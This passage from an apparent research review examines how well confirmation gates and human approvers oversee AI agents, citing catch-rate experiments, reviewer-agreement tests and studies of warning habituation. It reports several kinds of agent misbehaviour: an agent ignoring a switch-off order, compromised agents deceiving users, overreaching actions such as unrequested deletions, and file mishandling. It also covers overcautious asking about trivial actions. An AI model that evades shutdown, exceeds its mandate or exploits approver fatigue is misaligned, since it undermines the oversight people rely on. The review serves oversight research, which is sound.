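If the agent always asks without describing the code, the user should approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The agent does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. If the agent said in each request which code it wanted to run, the user could approve both good combinations and refuse both bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, leaving every decision to a rational person loses nothing. But in some games, giving the person more information or letting the agent send a limited message makes the agent defer less under the best strategy.

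Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, examine the assumptions that asking carries no penalty and that the game is played once. They describe a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks for permission before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. They argue that people should want an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its confidence matches how often it is right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also includes a penalty for asking. If the penalty is above zero, an agent with no uncertainty does better by not asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

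When the game has many rounds, a robot may ignore an order to switch off after its first proposal fails, because it could still propose something useful. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the task. Refusing an action with a comment in Claude Code has a similar effect.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent decides whether to act or ask while the person decides whether to trust it or oversee it. A review takes place only if the agent asks and the person oversees. By design, the person cannot override an agent that acts without asking, which resembles trained confirmation.

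These results are of little help in predicting whether today's agents will ask. Neth points out that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents asked before completing the task in fewer than a third of runs. The calculations are more useful to developers deciding where to place an enforced gate, because they show that developers need to measure the catch rate, the rate of wrong refusals and the burden of asking.

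### Sorting actions by reversibility and harm

Developers rarely know how likely an action is to be harmful, but they can often estimate how bad the harm would be. Huang and Zhou classify actions by reversibility and by impact, meaning the damage if the action is wrong. In the cost rule, both are part of *L*, which includes the cost of recovery and any damage that recovery can't repair.

The next table shows how much *L* matters when a good action saves ten minutes, a question takes 30 seconds, and the approver catches half of the harmful actions and never refuses a good one. The losses are illustrative.

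| Loss if the action is harmful | Possible example | Asking beats acting if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Restoring a file from version history | 20% |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | Correcting an email sent to the wrong customers | 0.5% |
| About four working weeks | Rebuilding a database that has no backup | 0.01% |

For the database, asking a person is worthwhile even if only one deletion in 10,000 is harmful. But once the chance of harm passes about 0.2%, refusing is better than asking, because the approver would miss half of the harmful deletions. A developer who expects a higher rate of mistaken deletions than that should remove the agents' ability to delete databases, unless the approvers catch far more than half of the harmful deletions.

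Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how much impact it has. A short message to a colleague is irreversible but usually matters little, while a faulty release may be easy to roll back but still lose a shop thousands of orders. A gate based only on reversibility would require confirmation for the message but not for the release.

Developers can also reduce *L* instead of asking. Huang and Zhou give the example of OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, which can run without approvals because it runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage. Backups and delayed deletion also reduce *L*. These measures work for changes to files and databases, but they can't recall an email or payment after it leaves the system.

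Sorting can also make a gate cheaper. Suppose ten of 1,000 actions are harmful, each harmful action causes a loss of 20, and the approver is the same. Asking about all 1,000 prevents a loss of 100 and costs 50, for a net gain of 50. If the developer can pick out 200 actions that include nine of the harmful ones, asking about only those 200 prevents a loss of 90 and costs 10. The net gain rises to 80, even though one harmful action never reaches the approver.

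Huang and Zhou warn that categories can be too coarse or too fine. A rule that covers every shell command stops many safe actions, while one with hundreds of exceptions is hard to maintain. A command's name is also often not enough to classify it, as the branch-deletion incident showed.

### How far reviewers agree on the labels

Even with good categories, people may disagree about which actions belong in them. Turan tested this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) with 125 actions by coding agents. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The set deliberately favoured hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package, and 12 that looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages.

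Language models then labelled the same actions while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which Turan describes as moderate.

Fleiss' kappa measures how far the agreement among several reviewers exceeds chance. It equals (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the average share of reviewer pairs that agree on an action and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often the reviewers use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the reviewers had used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would be one third, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that pairs agreed on about 68% of actions.

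Most of the disagreement involved the pragmatic reviewer. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two reviewers, was 0.71 between the cautious and compliance reviewers, but only 0.42 between the cautious and pragmatic reviewers and 0.47 between the pragmatic and compliance reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious reviewer labelled 45 safe. At least 42 actions, a third of the set, would have run without a question under the pragmatic reviewer's labels but not under the cautious reviewer's.

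Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people. Turan gave them different attitudes to risk, so some of the disagreement was built in. But language models may also share blind spots that people don't have, which would make them agree too much, so it is unclear whether human reviewers would agree more or less than the 0.52 measured here. The choice of hard cases probably lowered agreement compared with ordinary work. Fleiss' kappa also counts a disagreement between "safe" and "block" the same as one between "safe" and "needs approval", though the first is much more serious.

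The result is still plausible, because two reviewers can agree on what an action will do and disagree on whether the risk is acceptable. Installing an unfamiliar package may be routine on a student's laptop and unacceptable at a bank. These reviewers disagree about *L* or *c* in the cost rule, so more information about the command won't settle the question. The organisation that would bear the loss has to choose the threshold. The majority of the three reviewers matched Turan's own label for 74% of actions, but this agreement doesn't prove the majority was right, because those labels were also one person's judgments.

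Turan also tested an automated guard that scored each action's risk and decided whether to ask a person. The penalty was 50 for letting through an action that the guard should have blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for asking unnecessarily. With this scoring, asking about almost everything gave the lowest penalty. To miss no dangerous actions, the guard had to send nearly every safe one for review as well.

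This result doesn't show that real agents should ask about almost everything, because Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as dangerous, a far higher share than an approver would normally see. In setting the costs, Turan also assumed that a person would catch every dangerous action the guard sent, but dropped that assumption in a separate model of fatigue. At those costs, asking is worthwhile once the chance that an action needs blocking exceeds 2%. If the approver caught only 13.6% of such actions, that threshold would rise to about 15%.

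## Do people catch a dangerous action when they are asked?

In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest direct test of this question. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered an agent's permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

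The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Claude Code's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With so many testers, the human catch rate is unlikely to fall outside about 12% to 16% through chance alone.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other counts follow by subtraction.

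| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both checkers, they would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That catch rate is only 0.6 percentage points higher than the classifier's alone, but 76 points higher than a person's alone.

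The testers also did worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier wrongly allowed. They caught six of these 116 commands, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, and chance would rarely produce so large a shortfall. Some of the commands probably resembled harmless ones, so both the testers and the classifier missed them.

The 89.6% figure is based on the assumption that people would behave the same way in a combined system. An approver who saw only a few requests, after the classifier had removed the worst, might read each one more carefully, or might assume that the classifier had already caught all the dangerous ones.

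### Early and late in a session

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to make the swap, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from differences between testers.

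Tiredness within a session accounts for few of the misses. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If all testers had done as well as this early group, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. However, some testers may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work.

### How far the result can be trusted

The catch rate in the experiment was probably lower than it would be in ordinary use. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them, whereas someone whose own customer database is at risk has more reason to read a command. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its post but paid developers in a chart caption, so it is also unclear how familiar they were with the command line. People who rarely use one would find a dangerous command harder to recognise.

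Other features probably raised the figure. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people careful, unless they thought speed mattered most. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and because the researchers had inserted them, they probably had little to do with the task. Real mistakes are often harder to see. The command in the branch-deletion incident, for example, was a plausible reading of the user's request.

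The researchers did not tell the testers which behaviour they were measuring. This makes the result more realistic, because a warning to look out for dangerous commands would have raised the catch rate, and users get no such warning at work.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to make the classifier the default. This could have widened the gap between the classifier and the testers, though it doesn't change how often the testers approved. Anthropic built the classifier to block destructive and irreversible commands, so a test made up of clear examples favours it. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either the classifier or the testers. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and testers who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored 13.6% without recognising any danger.

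Even if having something at stake tripled the catch rate, approvers would still let through about 59% of clearly dangerous commands.

### What approval rates can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic also found that users reject 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of plans, in which the agent describes how it intends to carry out a task and asks for approval.

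Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve single actions by reflex. That may be right, but the 97% approval rate isn't enough to establish it. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, as in the earlier example, an approver could reach 97% by catching all five and wrongly refusing 2.5% of the harmless requests, or by catching only 13.6% of the dangerous requests and wrongly refusing a slightly larger share of the harmless ones.

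The contrast with plans shows that users don't approve everything they see, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or because the agent has misunderstood the goal, whereas a request to run the project's tests leaves little to dispute. A user who read both with equal care would produce the same figures if 39% of plans and 3% of single actions needed changing.

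The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have made fewer bad requests or users may have paid less attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems allow for repeated approval reflecting fatigue rather than preference. To measure attention, researchers need to test users with requests that the researchers already know are harmful.

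### When judging requests is the whole task

People are much better at catching dangerous actions when they have nothing else to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

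One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each request. They were clearly telling the two kinds apart, but Anthropic's experiment can't show whether its testers were.

The results varied widely between actions. Only four of the 34 refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but many people would probably welcome such a call. Twenty-two refused the unrequested permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, and 27 refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call raises the catch rate to 67.6%, but more than a third of the group still approved the deletion.

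The study probably made people more alert than they would be at home. Before the simulated day began, participants judged examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, so they already had permissions in mind. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

Yan's other two groups faced the same seven overstepping actions with fewer prompts. In one, an AI model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, to a person. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overstepping actions, so a shorter list with a higher share of bad requests did not make them more successful. In the other group, participants first wrote rules for allowing, refusing or asking about each kind of action. Most chose to be asked, and they then approved 66.8% of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Yan added some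 people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt and knew their job was to review requests caught the dangerous action 45% of the time.

Even the approvers in Yan's first group would add little where mistakes are common and very harmful. In the earlier example, one action in ten is harmful, and a harmful action loses 20 times what a good one gains. With this group's error rates, asking is worth 0.04 before counting the interruption, compared with zero for refusing every action.

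### When people have other work to do

People who approve an agent's actions are usually trying to finish a job. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people in this position notice that an agent is working against them. Each of the 303 participants completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or preparing a medical report, with agents that the researchers had compromised. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

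Among participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every response. The condition closest to a confirmation gate was a dialog that interrupted the task when the agent produced suspicious output, and 25% noticed something there. Across the whole study, only 2.7% correctly identified what had happened, although 75.3% had said beforehand that they were confident of spotting problems with AI.

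Technical expertise did not help. With the disclaimer alone, 6.8% of the domain professionals noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of the others. The gap is only a few people, so it weakly supports the paper's claim that experts are more susceptible. People tended to notice problems more often in tasks they rated as more serious, but even in the medical task, which they rated the most dangerous of the nine, they noticed a problem in only 7.3% of cases.

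The comparison between warnings needs some caution because the paper's method description gives about 100 people per group, but its results list 183, 60 and 60. The 8.6% figure is also not strictly a catch rate, because the study measured what people reported afterwards rather than whether they refused a particular action.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a more explicit duty to check the agent's work. Each programmer completed six tasks with a coding agent and handed over the result when satisfied. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

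The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. It was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions turned out, but they also had more practice by the second round, so the feedback may not explain the whole improvement. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though that second result comes from just six people.

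Their confidence was a poor guide to their success. They rated it four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference is presumably the time needed to make the repair.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once with an agent that controls a web browser. The agent asks for approval before irreversible actions, and users can also watch it and take over. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 still ended with a wrong result. In one, a participant ordering a pizza with side dishes read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket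 and believed it, although the basket contained only two. In a later study by the same researchers, 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned display but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, compared people browsing alone with people supervising the AI agent Operator on web pages that used 16 manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. The supervisors almost always examined the action when Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. Between those requests, they tended to accept its choices without much thought.

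People supervising an agent avoided ten of the 16 manipulative designs more often than people browsing alone, four equally often and two less often. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, apparently by including the ties.) Supervisors often avoided a design by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, without recognising the manipulation. They reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than people browsing alone, because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected. A person can therefore give a confirmation request their full attention and still miss a problem elsewhere on the page.

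### Why the catch rates differ so much

The results range from under 10% to about 60%, but the studies put people in very different positions.

| Study | What people were doing | How common the problems were | Caught or noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, disclaimer only | Completing tasks with an agent | Every task | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | Coding, interrupted by prompts | One prompt in each session | 13.6% |
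| Dissanayake and colleagues | Checking and handing over an agent's code | Two silent defects in six tasks | 39% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Judging requests | Seven of 18 requests | 59.6% |

The clearest pattern is that people catch more dangerous actions when checking is their main task. The two lowest figures come from people who were trying to get something else done, while participants in Yan's study could only decide.

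People may also catch more bad requests when those requests are frequent, since finding them gives people a reason to keep looking. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues manipulated the agent in every task and recorded the lowest detection rate of all. This was probably because their participants had no sign that anything was wrong and so nothing to learn from.

The studies also differ in how much of the problem the approver could see. Yan's participants could compare a plain description, such as the purchase of a lounge pass, with a short list of tasks. A programmer looking for a silent defect had to read the code and work out what it would do in unusual cases. A shell command falls somewhere in between, because the approver can see the full text but has to know what it does.

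Finally, the studies count different things as failures. Approving an unrequested phone call and approving a command that destroys data both count, but approving the call may be reasonable. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods an AI agent would favour, and 50 experienced analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time. Neither method was wrong, so this is not a miss rate, but it suggests that experts can defer to an agent even while working through a problem with it.

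Because of these differences, a catch rate measured for one kind of gate may not apply to another. Anthropic's 13.6% is the best available estimate for frequent prompts during programming. The results of Yan and of Tang and colleagues suggest that people probably catch more at a gate that appears a few times a week, before a payment described in plain words. But no study here measured how often people catch rare, irreversible actions in their own work. Nor did any find a catch rate close to 98%, the rate needed for confirmations alone to explain the risk reduction OpenAI reported for Operator.

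Evidence from real use is scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical research on oversight uses controlled and largely artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI systems in real settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, nobody judged the action because the user had let actions run without prompts. Some users had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.) These reports can't provide a catch rate, because people seldom report a dangerous action that they refused.

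## Why does approving become a reflex?

Rubber-stamping has at least four causes. An approver may have stopped noticing a prompt that looks the same every time, may assume a request is harmless because almost all of them are, may trust the agent to be right, or may not understand what the action would do. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, showing fewer prompts may help an approver who has stopped noticing them, but not one who can't read a shell command.

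Few researchers have tested these causes on people who approve an agent's actions, so most of the evidence comes from older studies of software warnings, medical screening and baggage inspection. People probably treat an ordinary permission prompt less carefully than they treated the warnings in these studies, because a warning signals that something may be wrong, while a permission prompt often only describes an action.

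### Habituation to a repeated prompt

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person has encountered before, and it can happen even when the person is fully rested. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

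In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 15 people for five days, scanning their brains and tracking their eyes each day. The participants viewed a set of security warnings several times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points during each three-second display on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Some of the software pictures were new every day, which let the researchers separate habituation from general tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week.

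People who recognise a warning may need less time to understand it, so looking at it less doesn't prove that they decide badly. To measure decisions, the same team ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and had checked with a quiz that they knew the list. The students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% at the end.

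This experiment isolates habituation unusually well. The students knew which permissions to reject, and more than a third of the warnings contained one, so neither ignorance nor rarity explains the decline. They also saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, which is not a heavy load. Among the 47 students who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, the rejection rate fell only to 76%, compared with 55% among those who always saw the same design. Boredom with the study might have contributed to the decline, as might the discovery that nothing bad happened after a risky installation, but both should have affected the two groups alike, so the repeated design probably caused much of the difference.

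Wang and colleagues note that a single task given to a coding agent, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

Vance and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) that resembles Anthropic's test with swapped commands. Users answered a rapid series of dialogs, and when the contents then changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a later experiment, the share who noticed a change fell to about a third when a dialog was shown more often. The 14% is close to the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were quite different, so this is probably a coincidence.

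Habits can also carry over from one kind of dialog to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. People accepted more often when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, and less often when it asked politely or when its buttons made clear that they had a choice. Böhme and Köpsell argue that licence agreements have trained people to click without reading. If so, an approver may already have the reflex when an agent makes its first request, which would help explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly even early in a session.

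### Why people heed some warnings and not others

Habituation isn't the whole explanation, because people heed most of the warnings in everyday software, as Akhawe and Felt (2013) found in *Alice in Warningland*. They used data that browsers reported automatically to record what people did after 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table gives the share that users clicked through to reach the site.

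| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Wang and colleagues compare permission prompts to certificate warnings and put the share that users click through without reading at over 90%. These field data show much lower rates. Laboratory studies of older browser designs did find rates of 90% or more, but laboratories can make people careless. In one such study, more than 40% of participants reported that the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have been influenced by their setting in the same way.

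The differences between warnings are roughly what one would expect if people respond to how often a warning is right. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always correct. A certificate warning may mean that someone is intercepting the connection or that the site's owner made a setup mistake, and the browser usually can't tell which. People who have seen many harmless certificate errors have some reason to ignore the next one.

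The design of a warning also affects how often people click through it. Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users for the same underlying problem. Part of this 37-percentage-point gap reflects which warnings were counted. For certain important sites, Chrome blocked access instead of offering a choice, which could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome asked on every visit. A user who turned back from one faulty site and clicked through to another nine times would have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. But when Google later redesigned Chrome's warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, so people who had seen the old warning for years could still respond to a better one.

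In Chrome, Akhawe and Felt found signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error made up 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time, with about half of those clicks coming within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings, and users clicked through them 57% of the time, with half of those clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. But the most common error may have appeared more often on sites that users already knew to be safe, such as an office's internal server, so a fast click could repeat a sensible earlier decision. Akhawe and Felt doubt this explanation because the type of error made little difference in Firefox, but their Firefox figures cover only people who had already started to add an exception for the site.

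### When danger is rare

Approvers also learn how often a request is dangerous. This differs from habituation, because someone who approves three payments a year will hardly get used to the prompt but may still never have seen a dangerous request.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether 14 radiologists who screen for breast cancer miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into the radiologists' normal work. About 1% of all the cases they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session. With cancer in half the cases, they missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in normal work, and at least one of them found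 each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the second session took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew it was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated when they think the patients are real, which would have made the difference between the sessions smaller. Still, knowing that someone was checking their answers could have made the radiologists more careful in the laboratory.

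When problems are rare, people may miss more of them because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one or because they look less thoroughly. Demanding stronger evidence would also reduce false alarms. If the radiologists had changed only in that way, the usual statistical model of such decisions implies that false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%. False alarms fell only to 20%, which suggests that the radiologists also looked less thoroughly, though 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

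When threats are rare, people inspecting baggage become less willing to report one, look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common. It adds that some of these misses may happen because people get so used to answering "no" that they respond before they have finished looking. An approver who has clicked "yes" 50 times in a row could make the same mistake.

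The effect can be very large for the rarest dangers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from an airport screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, so expectation alone may not explain the gap.

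These results may not transfer fully to confirmation gates, because reading one line of text is a different task from searching a crowded image. In Yan's study of permission prompts, a higher share of bad requests didn't raise the catch rate, but bad requests were common in both groups, so this doesn't contradict the search studies. Those studies found the steep rise in misses when around 1% of images contained a target, which is closer to the share of bad requests an approver would see in ordinary use.

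Doctors have a similar problem with software that warns them about unsafe prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many alerts don't matter for the patient in question, so an override isn't necessarily a mistake. Neither this range nor the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts measures how many real dangers people miss.

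Paying little attention to rare dangers can be reasonable. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous and an approver spends eight seconds on each request, as Yan's participants did, the approver reads for about 27 minutes per dangerous request. That is little time to spend protecting a production database but a lot to spend protecting files that anyone can restore in a minute. The same prompt often covers both, so an approver who has sensibly learned to skim file edits may also skim a database deletion.

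### Trust in a system that is usually right

An approver might still inspect a request despite knowing that dangers are rare, but one who trusts the agent may assume it has already done the checking.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on how people monitor automated systems and use their advice. It found that people monitor a system poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. People who rely on an automated aid may also overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. Approving an agent's mistaken command is similar to following wrong advice, because an agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it.

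Most approvers do have competing tasks, and in the studies of AI agents, too, people did worst when checking was not their main job.

Few participants in the study by Li and colleagues noticed anything unusual, although every task contained a problem. Rarity can't explain this result, and three tasks are too few for much habituation. Participants may have trusted the agent's output, or they may not have known what a correct answer looked like. The study can't separate these explanations.

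Confidence in one's own judgment can have a similar effect. Akhawe and Felt found that users of Linux, which is popular with technically skilled people, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users clicked through 9%. Linux offers no special protection against fake websites, so these users were probably not making better decisions. They may have felt safer or been more curious about the blocked site. However, Linux users were more cautious than Windows users about malware warnings in Chrome.

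As agents improve, people have more reason to trust them and dangerous requests become rarer, so catch rates may fall further. A better agent can still be safer overall. Approvers who catch 13.6% of dangerous actions let 86.4% through. If a new agent proposed half as many dangerous actions and its approvers caught none of them, the number that ran would still fall by about 42%. But that improvement would come entirely from the agent, because the gate would no longer add any protection.

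### Requests that the approver can't judge

Some approvers read a request carefully and still can't tell whether it is safe. Akhawe and Felt summarise interviews in which researchers asked 20 people whether a friend should ignore a certificate warning on a bank's website. The interviewees had no other task and no reason to hurry. Those with advanced knowledge of browsers advised against it, but the novices would have gone ahead because they didn't understand what the warning meant.

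People who don't understand a warning rarely look for help. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. In Firefox, nobody in the sample opened the "Technical Details" section, and only 3% of those who reached the dialog for adding an exception viewed the certificate. It seems unlikely that nearly all of these users already knew enough.

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved in an agent's security decisions because only they know what they want. This is a good reason to ask them, but they may not know whether a command will do what they want. For example, a user who wants to keep the shared branches can easily approve deleting them if the prompt shows a search pattern instead of a list of branches.

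Permission rules pose the same problem. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice permits almost any action. Some users surely understand this and accept the risk. Others may think they have only approved a routine tool, not realizing that they have disabled most of the confirmation gate.

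Skill seemed to help in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues but not in the one by Li and colleagues. This may be because the programmers in the first study could test the code themselves, while Li's participants mostly had to trust the facts the agent gave them.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each request uses up some of an approver's attention, then beyond a certain point a gate that asks more often could let more danger through. Turan simulated this with the automated guard and the 125 coding actions from the labelling test, but with a reviewer who tires. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *l* is

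*r*(*l*) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest possible catch rate, which Turan set at 0.2. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to request 25. Each later request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, so it falls to 70% at request 40 and to the minimum of 20% at request 65.

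A guard needs to send enough actions for review that dangerous ones don't run unseen, but not so many that they wear the reviewer out. Turan varied the share sent to find the best balance.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
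| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending everything for review lets through 57% of the dangerous actions (about 47 of 83), compared with 42% (about 35) at the best setting. The extra reviews do more harm than good because they use up attention the reviewer needs for later requests.

This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve, and the advantage of a middle setting follows from that choice. The exact figures also depend on the order of the actions. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, the formula would give about 52% for sending everything, so the dangerous actions presumably came somewhat later than average.

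The field experiment by Vance and colleagues provides a rough check on the curve. Each student saw about 71 warnings over three weeks. If attention never recovered, Turan's formula with a capacity of 25 would put the catch rate at 20% by the end. If it recovered fully every night, the rate would stay at 100%, because nobody saw close to 25 warnings in a typical day. Students who saw the unchanging design ended at 55%, between the two. A realistic model would need to include partial recovery, as well as habituation even at a light load.

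The model's most important weakness is that it assumes a fresh reviewer is perfect. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes from the start, so the simulated losses are too low. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is worse than Turan's simulated reviewer does when exhausted.

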